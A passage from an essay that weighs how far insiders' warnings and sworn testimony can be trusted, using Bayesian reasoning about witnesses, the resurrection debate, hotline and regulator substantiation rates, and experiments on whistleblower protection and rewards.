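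*Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy?* (2025) turns this kind of argument into a formula, adapting a model that David Grimes built to test modern conspiracy theories. If each of *n* conspirators has a chance *p* of confessing in any year, the chance of at least one confession in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ. For three people who each have a 10 percent chance of confessing in any year, this comes to 27 percent after one year, 47 percent after two and more than 95 percent after ten. The paper treats the absence of a confession by then as evidence that there was no secret. But with a yearly chance of 1 percent, the probability after ten years is only about a quarter, so the argument depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure. It also assumes that the conspirators decide independently. And it tests only for lying, because people who are honestly mistaken have nothing to confess, however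 many years pass.

The formula that gave 86 percent for the battery company also applies here. A lone warning was unremarkable in that case because there were many chances for somebody to speak. By the same reasoning, a long silence is remarkable when there have been many chances for somebody to confess.

In 1794 the English clergyman William Paley replied to David Hume's argument that no testimony could establish a miracle unless its falsehood would be more miraculous still. Paley imagined twelve men, known to be honest and sensible, who report a miracle they saw. The governor tells each man separately to admit a fraud or be hanged. They all refuse to confess, and he hangs them. Paley was sure that no sceptic would disbelieve them. The example is well constructed because it combines three features that few real cases have together. The men's good sense is evidence of their competence, their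 acceptance of death is evidence of their sincerity, and the separate interviews address the worry that they were encouraging one another to hold out.

Nietzsche, writing in 1888, denied that any martyr had ever had anything to do with truth. He asked whether a cause becomes worth more because somebody has died for it, and thought that the deaths of martyrs had misled people by making errors honourable. In terms of the formula, he was saying that a willingness to die doesn't change *a*/*b*. That is right, but the death is still evidence if listeners have reason to suspect a lie. In that case, a sacrifice can raise the ratio from near 1 to near the ceiling, as it did for the engineer.

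In *The Argument from Miracles* (2009), a philosophical defence of the resurrection of Jesus, Timothy and Lydia McGrew distinguish dying for an ideology from dying to attest a fact one has witnessed. This distinction answers the familiar objection that people often die for false beliefs. They quote Robert Jenkin, who argued about three centuries ago that other religions have zealots but only Christianity has martyrs in the original sense of witnesses. A kamikaze pilot had not seen for himself that his cause was just, whereas the disciples said that they had seen, touched and eaten with a man who had been dead.

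People can hold an ideology sincerely whether it is true or false, so *b* is high. They are much less likely to be wrong about whether they had breakfast with somebody. This distinction holds whatever one thinks of the example, and it applies to the engineer too, who could more easily be wrong about her forecast than about the burning cell.

The McGrews make a second argument, which would raise the ceiling if it held in general. A gambler in a frenzy may offer odds of a hundred to one on red, and a surgeon may offer the same odds that an operation will work. But if their own children's lives depended on the outcome, the gambler would soon reconsider, while the surgeon might well go ahead. So the prospect of a large sacrifice may discourage people whose beliefs rest on poor evidence, as well as liars. The formula above leaves this out because it gives every believer the same chance of speaking.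 If engineers who were right about the danger resigned 10 percent of the time and those who were wrong only 5 percent, the ceiling would double from 4 to 8, and the probability of danger could reach 47 percent.

How often this happens is an empirical question. It seems plausible for the engineer, who would surely look at her data again before giving up a career. But the gambler reconsiders because he half knows he is guessing. Someone who has misread a gauge has no such doubt, and the prospect of losing her job will help her find the mistake only if it makes her read the gauge again.

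### Thirteen witnesses

The McGrews also quantify the strength of the disciples' testimony. They count thirteen people who claimed to have seen the risen Jesus and were willing to die for saying so, some of whom were killed. For each one, they judge the testimony at least 1,000 times likelier if the resurrection happened than if it did not. If the thirteen testimonies are independent, the ratios multiply to 10³⁹. Including the reports of the women at the tomb (a ratio of 100) and the conversion of Paul (1,000) raises the combined ratio to 10⁴⁴. That would raise a starting probability of one in 10⁴⁰ to more than 99.99 percent.

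Likelihood ratios can also be multiplied for warnings about a battery cell. If thirteen engineers warned about the cell independently, each with a ratio of 4, the combined ratio would be about 67 million, but it would be only 4 if they had all based their warnings on the same misleading log.

The McGrews take the objection seriously and quote two statisticians who pressed it. John Venn wrote in 1888 that agreement among witnesses is powerful only if there is no chance of collusion, and that one can seldom rule collusion out. A century later, William Kruskal advised, "Do not multiply lightly." The disciples knew one another well and had every opportunity to talk.

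They reply that dependence between witnesses can count for or against a claim, according to whether the witnesses' agreement is easier to explain if the claim is true or if it is false. In *More on independence after a recent conversation* (2024), Lydia McGrew supposes that she lives in Kalamazoo, Michigan, and that someone reports seeing her at a church there one Sunday morning. That report makes a second one from the same service more likely. The two reports are dependent because she was there, so their dependence is no reason to discount them.

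The 2009 paper applies this to the threat of death. News that one disciple had been executed would normally frighten the others into silence, and would frighten liars most. If the disciples gave each other courage instead, that too is easier to explain if they knew they were telling the truth, since a fraud is unlikely to be moved by another's willingness to die for a story they both made up. The McGrews conclude that multiplying the ratios understates the evidence.

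This is a good argument against a conspiracy, and it also applies to whistleblowers. Three employees who each keep to their story after watching the others lose their jobs are very unlikely to have invented it together. The argument is much weaker against a shared mistake, because people who are sincerely wrong can encourage each other just as well as people who are right, at least when the mistake looks to all of them just as the truth would.

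The McGrews answer that such a mistake is extremely improbable when the testimony is so detailed. But a figure like 10³⁹ requires a degree of improbability that hardly anyone could justify. They discuss the possibility that God sent the disciples visions exactly like meetings with a living Jesus, although his body had not risen. By definition, this explains the disciples' testimony as well as a resurrection would. The paper puts its probability, supposing there was no resurrection, at less than one in a thousand. If it is one in ten thousand, and all the disciples had the visions, the combined ratio can't exceed 10,000, whether there were thirteen disciples or thirteen hundred. For the ratio to reach 10³⁹, the chances of all such shared explanations must add up to no more than one in 10³⁹. This is a good reason to agree with a commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *a bayesian argument for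 the resurrection of jesus*, who thought that a number of that size was a sign of a flawed argument. A ratio of 10,000 would still be very strong evidence, but it would not overcome a starting probability of one in 10⁴⁰.

The chance of an error that would mislead every witness at once also limits how credible a group of witnesses can be. Arif Ahmed's *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015) argues that this limit applies even to witnesses who have never met. John Danaher explains the argument in *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018). Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, had claimed against Hume that enough independent witnesses could make any miracle credible, as long as each tells the truth more often than not. Ahmed imagines hundreds of sensible people in sealed cells around a stage, where they cannot influence one another. All of them write down that they saw a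 man walk across a tank of water. But if the walk was a trick, the first mistaken report shows that the trick was good, which makes the next mistaken report more likely. Suppose a trick good enough to fool everybody was nine times as probable as a miracle to begin with. Both would lead every spectator to write the same thing, so after 500 reports the trick is still nine times as probable.

McGrew replies that a stage illusion works on an audience kept at a distance, whereas the disciples said that they had touched Jesus and talked with him at length. The more detail the witnesses give, the harder it is to think of one mistake that would explain it all. This is a fair answer to the stage comparison, but it depends on the detailed accounts really coming from the witnesses. *Response Bayes, Skeptics, and the Resurrection* objects that apologists first establish that their sources are reliable,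 then hold that reliability fixed while the sources report one astonishing event after another. Each such report should also make a reader question the sources' reliability. Likewise, if an engineer who has already exposed one scandal goes on to announce that her managers are poisoning the town's water, she may have uncovered a second, but a listener should also reconsider her first warning.

The two sides agree that varied evidence is better than more evidence of the same kind. In Danaher's account of the water tank, it would help if some of the witnesses had built the stage and others had stood beneath it, because a trick that fooled the audience might not have fooled them. Suppose that only three employees at the battery company can judge the cell, and all three resign. If they all relied on the log from the ninth of March, the probability of danger is at most 31 percent. Suppose instead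 that one watched the cell burn, another found the separator thinning under a microscope, and the third opened parcels of scorched cells from the first customers. If each has a ratio of 4 and no single error could have misled them all, the combined ratio is 64 and the probability of danger is 88 percent.

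## How often do whistleblowers turn out to be right?

The battery engineer's figures are all made up. Real figures would require a count of insiders' warnings that proved true, and nobody keeps one. Companies and regulators do record how often they substantiate a report, meaning that an investigator judged the evidence to support it. A substantiated report can still be false, and the rate depends heavily on who investigates and which reports they leave out of the count. Most of the people in these records never gave up a career to speak, so the rates are for whistleblowers in general rather than for those who made a sacrifice.

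### Company hotlines

The largest set of records belongs to NAVEX, a company that runs hotlines for employees to report problems, anonymously if they wish. American law has required listed companies to have a reporting system of some kind since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed American firms. Few of the reports resemble a warning about a dangerous technology. About 55 percent concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, 8.1 percent concerned workplace safety, and only 0.7 percent concerned accounting, the subject Congress had in mind. The researchers could see how each company classified and closed a case but not what the reporter had written, so they had to rely on the employer's verdict.

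NAVEX's annual *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. The median organisation's substantiation rate was 44 percent, up from 41 percent in 2022. This rate is the share of reports that an investigation proved at least partly correct, excluding cases the employer closed for lack of information. An employer that receives 100 reports, closes 20 for lack of information and substantiates 35 of the other 80 therefore has a rate of 44 percent, although it has confirmed only 35 percent of the reports it received.

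The middle half of organisations substantiated between 28 and 62 percent of reports, and a tenth substantiated less than 8 percent. Employees' accuracy is unlikely to vary that much. Some of the spread is chance, since a company with 500 employees and a typical volume of reports gets only about eight a year. The rest probably has more to do with how thoroughly companies investigate and what they count as proof.

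The rate also depends on the subject. For individual subjects, NAVEX pools the reports from all its clients:

| Kind of allegation | Substantiated, 2022 | Substantiated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 75% | 83% |
| Misuse or theft of company assets | 67% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 46% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 65% | 64% |
| Accounting and auditing | 53% | 46% |
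| Bribery and corruption | 40% | 40% |
| Discrimination | 31% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 17% | 16% |

Product quality and safety is the category closest to a warning about technology, and its rate of 69 percent is encouraging. But the rate was 46 percent three years earlier, and the people filing reports can't have become that much more perceptive since. The increase seems more likely to come from a change in which companies supplied data or how they classified cases.

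Employers confirm most allegations of theft but few allegations of retaliation. Self-interest probably explains part of the difference, since the company is the victim of theft, while the culprit in retaliation is a manager. However, employers also confirm most reports of unsafe products, which embarrass the company. Retaliation and discrimination are harder to prove because the investigator has to establish why a manager did something, whereas anyone can check for a missing laptop or a cracked guard rail.

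### Why secondhand reports do better

One would expect eyewitnesses to be right more often than people who pass on what they heard. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?*, Stubben and Welch describe the opposite result. Using more than two million NAVEX reports from 2004 to 2017, they found that managers were 47.7 percent likelier to substantiate a secondhand report than a firsthand one. If managers upheld 40 of every 100 firsthand reports, for example, they would uphold about 59 of every 100 secondhand ones. (Harvard Business Review's *Leaders Find Hearsay More Credible Than Firsthand Reports* (2025) puts the gap higher, at "nearly twice as likely", for what appears to be the same set of reports.)

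Part of the surprise comes from the word "secondhand". Radical Compliance's *Study* (2019) explains that it covers both people who heard about misconduct from someone else and people who came across evidence of it by accident without seeing the act. An accountant who finds a forged invoice in a shared folder is a secondhand reporter on this definition, even though she has the invoice, because she did not see anyone forge it.

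The main explanation is that people with no stake in a matter tend to report it only when it seems serious. Stubben and Welch give the example of an employee who complains that a colleague moved his stapler, which hardly anyone would report on someone else's behalf. Welch writes in CFO that people with no stake have also usually done some checking of their own before they speak up. Firsthand reporters, by contrast, often want something for themselves, such as a promotion or a manager's dismissal, and they are far more numerous. Where the records showed how the reporter knew, 44.3 percent were directly involved, 20.6 percent had witnessed the events and just under 15 percent had the information secondhand.

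A complaint about a moved stapler may be true. A manager who dismisses it is judging its importance as much as its truth, so some of the gap may be unrelated to accuracy.

Fear of punishment could also widen the gap. An employee who helped to falsify the accounts knows exactly what happened, but may be too afraid to report it. If many of the best-informed witnesses stay silent about the worst wrongdoing, the firsthand reports that do arrive will be a poorer selection. Welch told Corporate Board Member, in *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*, that he could not tell from his data which of these explanations was right.

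In later experiments, Stubben, Burris and colleagues (2024), in *Not just hearsay and rumor*, found that managers suspect firsthand reporters of acting in their own interest but assume that secondhand reporters pass on only legitimate concerns. If so, managers may confirm secondhand reports more often partly because they trust them more, not only because the reports are better.

Some evidence suggests that secondhand reports are useful. Stubben and Welch found that companies that received more of them from employees had fewer lawsuits and lower settlements the following year, but did not find the same pattern for firsthand reports. This is a correlation, and companies where people report what they hear may be better run in other ways. Still, the fact that an insider learned of a danger from a colleague or a document is not enough reason to dismiss her warning. She is further from the event,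 but she may also be less likely to have a personal grievance.

### Allegations about nuclear plants

Employers judge hotline reports about themselves, but workers in the American nuclear industry can take their concerns to a regulator, and many of those concerns are about a hazardous technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024 covers 261 allegations, most of which contained one to three concerns. Over the five years to 2024, the commission substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about nuclear materials, a category that includes fuel plants, medical sources and industrial gauges. In 2024 the rates were 18 and 39 percent, with some cases still open.

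The reactor figure is well below the hotlines' 44 percent, but much of the difference could come from what the complaints are about. The largest single category in 2024 was discrimination, which here means punishing a worker for raising a safety concern. By the end of April 2025 the commission had not substantiated any of that year's discrimination concerns, although most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Employers also rarely confirm retaliation complaints, but this can't be entirely because they are protecting themselves, since a regulator with no manager to protect rarely confirms them either. Because discrimination concerns lower the overall rate, 22 percent is probably too low for a worker who reports a faulty valve.

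However, the count also includes reports that did not come from workers. Power companies reported 48 percent of the concerns about deliberate wrongdoing in 2024, often after an internal inquiry, and the commission's inspectors added more. If these reports are more reliable than workers' reports, the workers' rate is lower than the published one.

The share of warnings that prove right also depends on whether one counts concerns or allegations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* lists an allegation as substantiated if at least one of its concerns is. If each concern independently had a 22 percent chance of being substantiated, an allegation with two concerns would have a 39 percent chance, and one with three would have a 53 percent chance. Workers who raised more concerns per allegation would therefore have a better record even if their judgement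 were no better.

The Saint Lucie plant in Florida shows how much an investigation's findings can depend on whom the investigators interview. In 2024 the commission received 20 allegations from people on the site, up from four the year before, and many were about workers being afraid to raise problems. One team of inspectors interviewed 12 people from engineering, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and concluded that staff felt free to speak. Another evaluation, of about 75 people in the operations department, found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their superiors because of how senior managers had behaved. Both findings may be correct, since the departments differed. But if the inspectors had stopped after the first 12 interviews, the operators' complaints would have been recorded as unsubstantiated.

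### Choosing the denominator

In smaller official series, the share of whistleblowers found to be right depends heavily on which complaints are counted. The Independent National Whistleblowing Officer (INWO) is the final stage for whistleblowing complaints in Scotland's health service. According to its *2025-26 Complaints statistics*, INWO closed 181 complaints that year, 18 of them after an investigation. It fully or partly upheld 13, which is 72 percent of those it investigated but 7 percent of all those it closed. Neither figure measures accuracy well. INWO sent 44 percent of complaints back because the local process had not finished, which has no bearing on whether they were true.

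The Regulator of Social Housing's *Whistleblowing report 2024-25* (2025) records 36 disclosures to the English regulator, which investigated 21. None led or contributed to regulatory action, but such action requires much more than a true disclosure. A landlord might have repaired faulty boilers before the regulator finished its inquiries, or a breach might have been real but minor.

Kuang, Lee and Qin, in *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies*, cite American government figures for whistleblower claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act between 2006 and 2016. Only 20 percent ended well for the whistleblower, and the authorities dismissed 66 percent. The researchers take this as a sign that people often file frivolous claims, possibly for attention, revenge, or protection from being fired. However, these are claims that an employer retaliated against a worker,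 so their outcomes don't show whether the worker was right about the fraud. A worker who was right could lose because she can't show that reporting the fraud got her dismissed, and one who was wrong could win because the law protects people who reasonably believed what they reported.

Another American law, the False Claims Act, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the proceeds. The government then decides whether to join the suit. Its lawyers will want a strong case, but also one that recovers enough money to justify their time, so a decision not to join is weak evidence that the accusation is false.

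Comparing the Securities and Exchange Commission's awards with the number of tips it receives would be an even worse way to measure how often whistleblowers are right. Because of the $1 million threshold for awards, an accurate tip about a $300,000 fraud earns nothing. The commission also pays awards years after receiving the tips, so one year's awards are mostly for tips from earlier years.

Settlements reveal little about whether a whistleblower was right. A company may settle with a false accuser because a trial would cost more, or with an honest one so that no court rules on the facts. Workers who allege retaliation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can try mediation before any investigation, and about half of mediated cases have historically ended in a settlement. When a case settles, the commission's staff do not investigate who was right.

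### Errors in both directions

Many true reports fail because nobody looks into them properly. *Whistleblowing*, a study by Public Concern at Work and the University of Greenwich, covers 1,000 people who called a British advice line in 2009 and 2010. The most common response to their concerns was to do nothing. Only 20 percent of first attempts to raise a concern led to any investigation, compared with 52 percent of third attempts, and few callers had tried three times. The final outcome is known for only 62 cases. In half of those the wrongdoing had stopped, which suggests that it had been real, but people who call back to say how things ended may not be typical.

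Other reports fail because they contain too little detail to investigate. At the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois, an anonymous worker alleged in 2024 that staff were afraid to speak up, and the regulator found the complaint too vague to evaluate. NAVEX's clients substantiate 50 percent of reports from people who give their names and 34 percent of anonymous ones. Only 31 percent of anonymous reporters return to the system after filing, so investigators often have nobody to ask for the missing details. The gap therefore may not mean that people are more careful when they give their names.

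Investigators can also confirm claims that are weak or partly wrong. A manager might uphold a flimsy complaint against somebody he already wanted to dismiss. Employers also count partly correct reports as substantiated, so the battery engineer's report could count if her log were genuine, even if her theory about the separator were wrong.

Estimating how much these errors matter requires guessing the error rates. Suppose a company substantiates 44 percent of the reports it receives. If its investigators confirm 60 percent of true reports and mistakenly confirm 5 percent of false ones, then 71 percent of the reports are true. If they instead confirm 90 percent of true reports and 20 percent of false ones, only 34 percent are true. The same published rate is therefore compatible with reporters being usually right or usually wrong.

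Selective memory introduces a much stronger bias than either kind of investigator. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 warnings, 300 are true. If one in 50 true warnings and one in 700 false warnings become famous, there will be six famous whistleblowers who were right and one who was wrong, even though 70 percent of the warnings were false. This bias arises because a disaster that somebody predicted makes a better story than a product that turned out to be fine. The celebrated insiders from tobacco, finance and medicine can therefore show what a true warning looks like, but not how common true warnings are.

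### What a listener can take from the rates

When insiders report specific wrongdoing, most of the larger series show substantiation rates between about 20 and 50 percent, and rates for physical hazards reported to employers reach 60 or 70 percent. With the guessed error rates above, a substantiation rate of 44 percent could mean that between a third and 70 percent of reports are true, so a listener who knows nothing else might reasonably start near even odds. The rates are much less useful for judging the engineer's forecast that the cells will burn in people's homes. NAVEX clients typically close a case in about 28 days, which is long enough to check a log or a cracked guard rail but far too soon to learn whether a forecast comes true.

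## Are those who risk more right more often?

If the prospect of a heavy loss keeps liars quiet, warnings should be accurate more often where people lose more by speaking up. Researchers can't test this with the hotline figures, but in a laboratory they can set how much a person loses by speaking up and know for certain which reports are false.

### A workplace in a laboratory

Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018), in *Whistleblower Protection*, recruited 600 people, nearly all of them students in Hamburg, to play a 30-round game in groups of four that changed each round. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a third party. The employer first decided whether to break a rule. If she did, she gained 50 points and the third party lost 50 to 70. The employee could then ask the prosecutor to investigate, whether or not the employer had broken the rule. The prosecutor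 saw only whether a report had arrived. An investigation always revealed whether the employer was guilty, and a guilty employer paid a fine of 60 points. At the end of the round the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing instead of a wage of 40.

A computer randomly made half of the employees productive and half unproductive. A productive employee's work was worth 80 points to the employer, an unproductive one's was worth 30, and a replacement's was worth 70. An employer who cared only about money would keep the productive employees and dismiss the unproductive ones. Employees earned nothing for a true report, so the researchers relied on the employees' consciences.

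When the rules gave no protection, employers dismissed nearly all the unproductive employees, whether they had reported or not. They dismissed 30 percent of the productive employees who reported and only 1 percent of those who kept quiet. Reporting therefore put productive employees at much greater risk of dismissal but made little difference for unproductive ones. The two groups can be compared fairly because the computer had assigned the types at random.

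The productive employees, who had something to lose, were somewhat more reliable. They reported 64 percent of real misconduct and accused 14 percent of innocent employers. The unproductive employees, who had nothing to lose, reported 76 percent and accused 23 percent. A productive employee was thus 4.6 times as likely to report a guilty employer as an innocent one, compared with 3.3 times for an unproductive employee. The risk deterred some false reports, but it also deterred some true ones.

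### Protection with and without proof

The researchers then changed the rules so that some employers could not dismiss an employee who had reported them. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, distinguishes belief-based from fact-based protection. Belief-based protection covers anyone who reasonably believes that something is wrong, as the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act does. Fact-based protection starts only when an investigation or a court has confirmed the claim, which is closer to the traditional position in Germany.

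In the game, the simplest belief-based rule protected everyone who filed a report. A stricter version protected them only if the prosecutor chose to investigate, whatever the investigation found. The fact-based rule protected them only if the investigation found misconduct.

| Rule | Misconduct reported by unproductive / productive employees | Innocent employers accused by unproductive / productive employees | Reports that prosecutors investigated |
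|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 93% |
| Protection for any report | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 65% |
| Protection if the prosecutor investigates | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 79% |
| Protection if the report proves true | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 79% |

Protecting every report led to more true reports, but also to many false ones. Most of the false reports came from unproductive employees, who could keep their wage by filing any report, true or not. The rule removed a deterrent to reporting and also gave these employees a reason to lie, and they became only 1.2 times as likely to report a guilty employer as an innocent one.

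False reports also rose among productive employees, who had little need of protection because employers almost never dismissed them for staying quiet. Of 44 students who played this role with an innocent employer, 16 never reported falsely and 10 always did. Those 10 disliked risk more than the 16 did, so they may have reported to protect themselves against even a small chance of dismissal.

The fact-based rule kept nearly all of the extra true reports and none of the extra false ones. A productive employee was 16 times as likely to report when the employer was guilty as when the employer was innocent. That figure is imprecise, because the drop in false accusations from 14 to 5 percent could be due to chance. Honest employees had less to lose by reporting than they did without protection, and their reports were at least as credible, as we would expect from Penn and Számadó's account of signalling.

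Prosecutors responded to the quality of the reports. Compared with not investigating, a prosecutor gained 10 points by investigating a guilty employer and lost 20 by investigating an innocent one. A prosecutor who cared only about points should therefore have investigated only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. Without protection, 71 percent were true, but when every report earned protection, only 58 percent were. Under the rule that protected every report, prosecutors investigated 73 percent of reports in the first ten rounds and 57 percent in the last ten.

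Multiplying these rates shows how the false reports affected the true ones. Of 100 guilty employers, half with each kind of employee, about 70 would face a report without protection, and prosecutors would follow up 65 of those reports. If every report earned protection, 93 would face a report, but prosecutors would follow up only 60. Under the fact-based rule, 86 would face a report and prosecutors would follow up 68. The differences between 60, 65 and 68 are small, but the 23 extra reports from protecting everyone clearly did not lead to more follow-ups.

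The game exaggerates the danger of false reports in one respect, because every report looked the same to the prosecutor, whereas a real employee has to describe what happened and often hands over documents. The stakes were also tiny. The wage was worth €2.67, and only if that round counted towards the student's pay, so someone who would never lie to a real prosecutor might lie in the game.

The study also makes the fact-based rule look better than it would in practice, because its investigations were instant and never wrong. When the researchers let 30 percent of guilty employers escape detection, misconduct rose. Real courts can also take years. Heinisch, a geriatric nurse in Germany, had correctly reported her employer's misconduct, but several German courts refused to reverse her dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor. An employee who expects such a wait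 still expects to suffer for speaking up.

### Threats and silence

In the game, the employer learned who had reported her. Real managers often have to guess, but threats can still work. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an official who relies on complaints from someone who has seen the misconduct but can't prove it. The wrongdoer sees only whether the official intervenes, not the complaint itself, and can threaten to retaliate if the official does intervene.

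Suppose the battery engineer's manager is hiding burnt cells. An inspection would cost him $100,000. Retaliating harshly enough to deter the engineer from complaining would cost him another $200,000, because she might sue and he would have to replace her. If the regulator inspects only after complaints, the threat costs the manager nothing, because the engineer stays silent, no inspector comes, and he never has to retaliate.

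Now suppose the regulator inspects 60 percent of factories after a complaint and 30 percent of factories without one. If the manager silences the engineer, he faces a 30 percent chance of an inspection, and if one happens he has to pay for the retaliation too. His expected loss is 30 percent of $300,000, or $90,000. If he makes no threat and she complains, his expected loss is 60 percent of $100,000, or $60,000, so he is better off letting her speak. With these costs, a threat saves him money only if an inspection is more than three times as likely after a complaint as without one.

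The drawback is that the regulator inspects some honest factories and ignores some complaints. Chassang and Padró i Miquel advise finding a ratio between the two inspection rates at which people start complaining, then raising both rates together, say to 90 and 45 percent, until managers no longer gain from misconduct. The argument assumes that the manager would carry out an expensive threat, which he might not. But it explains why occasional random inspections can protect a whistleblower even when a promise of anonymity can't, because the manager can no longer infer from an inspection that somebody has talked.

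The model also applies to how a listener should interpret silence. A regulator who inspects only after complaints, and receives none, can't tell whether a factory is safe or its workers are afraid to complain. Chassang and Padró i Miquel mention the online marketplace eBay, where buyers and sellers could retaliate against bad reviews and 99.1 percent of feedback was positive. Because fear of retaliation may have kept people from leaving bad reviews, that figure doesn't show that 99.1 percent of transactions went well.

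### When several people accuse

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) describes conditions in which a second accuser should not make a listener more confident, though one usually does. In the paper's model, a boss can wrong any of several employees, each of whom knows only about her own case. A judge convicts the boss if he seems likely enough to have wronged at least one of them, and the boss retaliates against his accusers whenever he is not convicted.

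Suppose a boss has two employees, and it takes accusations from both to convict him. If he is calculating, he will wrong at most one of them, since a single accusation can't hurt him. The employee he wrongs therefore expects her colleague to have nothing to report. If she accused the boss, she would probably be alone, fail, and suffer for it. An employee he has not wronged, but who bears him a grudge, has more reason to expect a second accusation, because the boss may have wronged the other employee. This weakens the incentive to make an honest accusation and strengthens the incentive to make a false one.

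When a boss has several possible accusers, harsher punishment for conviction makes him more careful, and the accusations become almost worthless as evidence. If only one person could accuse him, harsher punishment instead makes her accusation highly informative. Pei and Strulovici suggest judging each accusation on its own instead of adding them up, or rewarding somebody who accuses alone.

This reasoning doesn't apply to faults in the battery cell itself. Everyone who tests a weak separator is testing the same fault, so an engineer who finds it can expect her colleagues to find it too. The reasoning fits better when the danger comes from what a manager asks of people separately. If he has told one of two engineers to falsify her log, she has good reason to fear that the other will have nothing to report.

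### Who suffers retaliation

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) is the source of the best-known figure for how often employers punish whistleblowers. The study covered all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In 82 percent of the cases where the researchers could follow an employee who had exposed the fraud, that employee was fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) note in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* that the sample was 17 people, so 82 percent is about 14.

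Dey and her co-authors had a larger sample, drawn from lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Of the employees, 79 percent described retaliation, and more than a third said their employer had fired them. These are the employees' own accounts, written for a lawsuit. Other research has found lower rates. Mechtenberg's group cite earlier studies with rates from 6 to 38 percent. In a 2024 survey by the Institute of Business Ethics, quoted in NAVEX's *How to build an anti-retaliation culture*, 46 percent of people who had raised a concern reported some disadvantage or retaliation.

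Whistleblowers in the lawsuits also lost less in the long run than the people Kenny's group studied who had left their roles. Incomes in the lawsuit group were up to $6,500 a year below those of similar colleagues, although the researchers had to estimate income from the neighbourhoods where people lived.

None of this shows whether employers punish accurate whistleblowers more than mistaken ones. Everyone in the sample of 17 had exposed a reported fraud, so none of them had been wrong. If companies mostly dismissed people whose warnings were true, because those warnings hurt the company, then a dismissal would itself be evidence for the warning.

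The indirect evidence suggests that retaliation depends more on who has power than on whether the warning is true. Bullock (2021) analysed a survey on sexual harassment among American federal employees and found that victims were more likely to suffer an adverse action at work if the harasser was a supervisor or if they reported the harassment. She argues that an employer has more reason to act against the victim when the harasser is the more valuable employee. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) found that companies with weaker governance were more likely to retaliate. A badly run company may also have more wrongdoing to report, so retaliation could accompany true warnings without being caused by their truth. On this evidence, a dismissal is a better indication of what the company is like than of whether the claim is true.

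### What happens when losing a job gets more expensive

A cut to unemployment benefits in North Carolina came closer to an experiment outside the laboratory. In 2013 the state reduced its maximum benefit from $535 to $350 a week and the maximum period from 26 weeks to 20. The most a dismissed worker could collect fell from about $14,000 to $7,000, so making a complaint that might get her fired became riskier.

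Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, compared sexual harassment charges in North Carolina with those in other southern states that had not changed their benefits. The charges were filed with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. After the cut, the share of North Carolina's charges that had merit rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30 percent.

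This is the best field evidence that complaints are better on average when complainants risk more. But Dahl and Knepper think the added risk discouraged true but weaker complaints rather than false ones. In their model, every victim has been harassed, and greater risk makes her wait until the harassment is severe or easy to prove. The agency also counted settlements as a sign of merit, and part of the rise may have come from employers who behaved worse once their staff were afraid to complain.

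Many people were already silent. By Dahl and Knepper's figures, at least one American worker in 28 experiences sexual harassment in a year, but only one worker in 11,000 files a charge, or about one for every 400 victims.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when states raised unemployment benefits, workers sent the regulator more safety complaints, and the regulator found more violations and imposed more penalties. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely. So some of the extra complaints must have been true, even if the average complaint was weaker. Dahl and Knepper also cite research in which serious injuries fell by 12 percent in states that gave whistleblowers legal protection in the 1970s and 1980s.

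The two findings can both be true. For example, 100 people might complain when the personal risk is high, and 30 of them might be right. If lowering that risk brings in 50 more people, of whom 10 are right, accuracy falls from 30 to 27 percent, but the number of real dangers reported rises from 30 to 40.

### Whether awards attract false claims

Financial awards offset what insiders lose by speaking, and sometimes far exceed it, so critics have long predicted that they would attract false claims. In their review *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards*, Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) complain that much of the writing about awards, including some by important institutions, has no empirical support or contradicts independent research. In a draft of the fraud study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) had concluded that awards for exposing fraud against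 the government helped to detect it "without increasing frivolous suits".

Dey and her co-authors tested this on more than 5,000 suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals court decisions had made suing more lucrative for whistleblowers in some parts of the United States. In those parts, whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits. The government spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit, the share of suits it joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent.

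In an earlier draft of the study, about 30 percent of the suits ended in a settlement. If the extra suits had all been worthless, that share should have fallen to about 28 percent, but it rose. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because one of the court decisions had given whistleblowers more bargaining power in settlement talks. The rise in suits that the government chose to join is stronger evidence that some of the extra suits had merit.

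The timing of payment probably explains why large awards did so little harm while a wage of 40 points produced so many lies in Hamburg. Under the rule that protected every report, a liar was paid as soon as he filed one. A whistleblower who sues for an award, which Dey and her co-authors value at about $140,000 on average, gets nothing unless the case recovers some money, so this kind of award works like the fact-based rule.

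### Checking instead of charging

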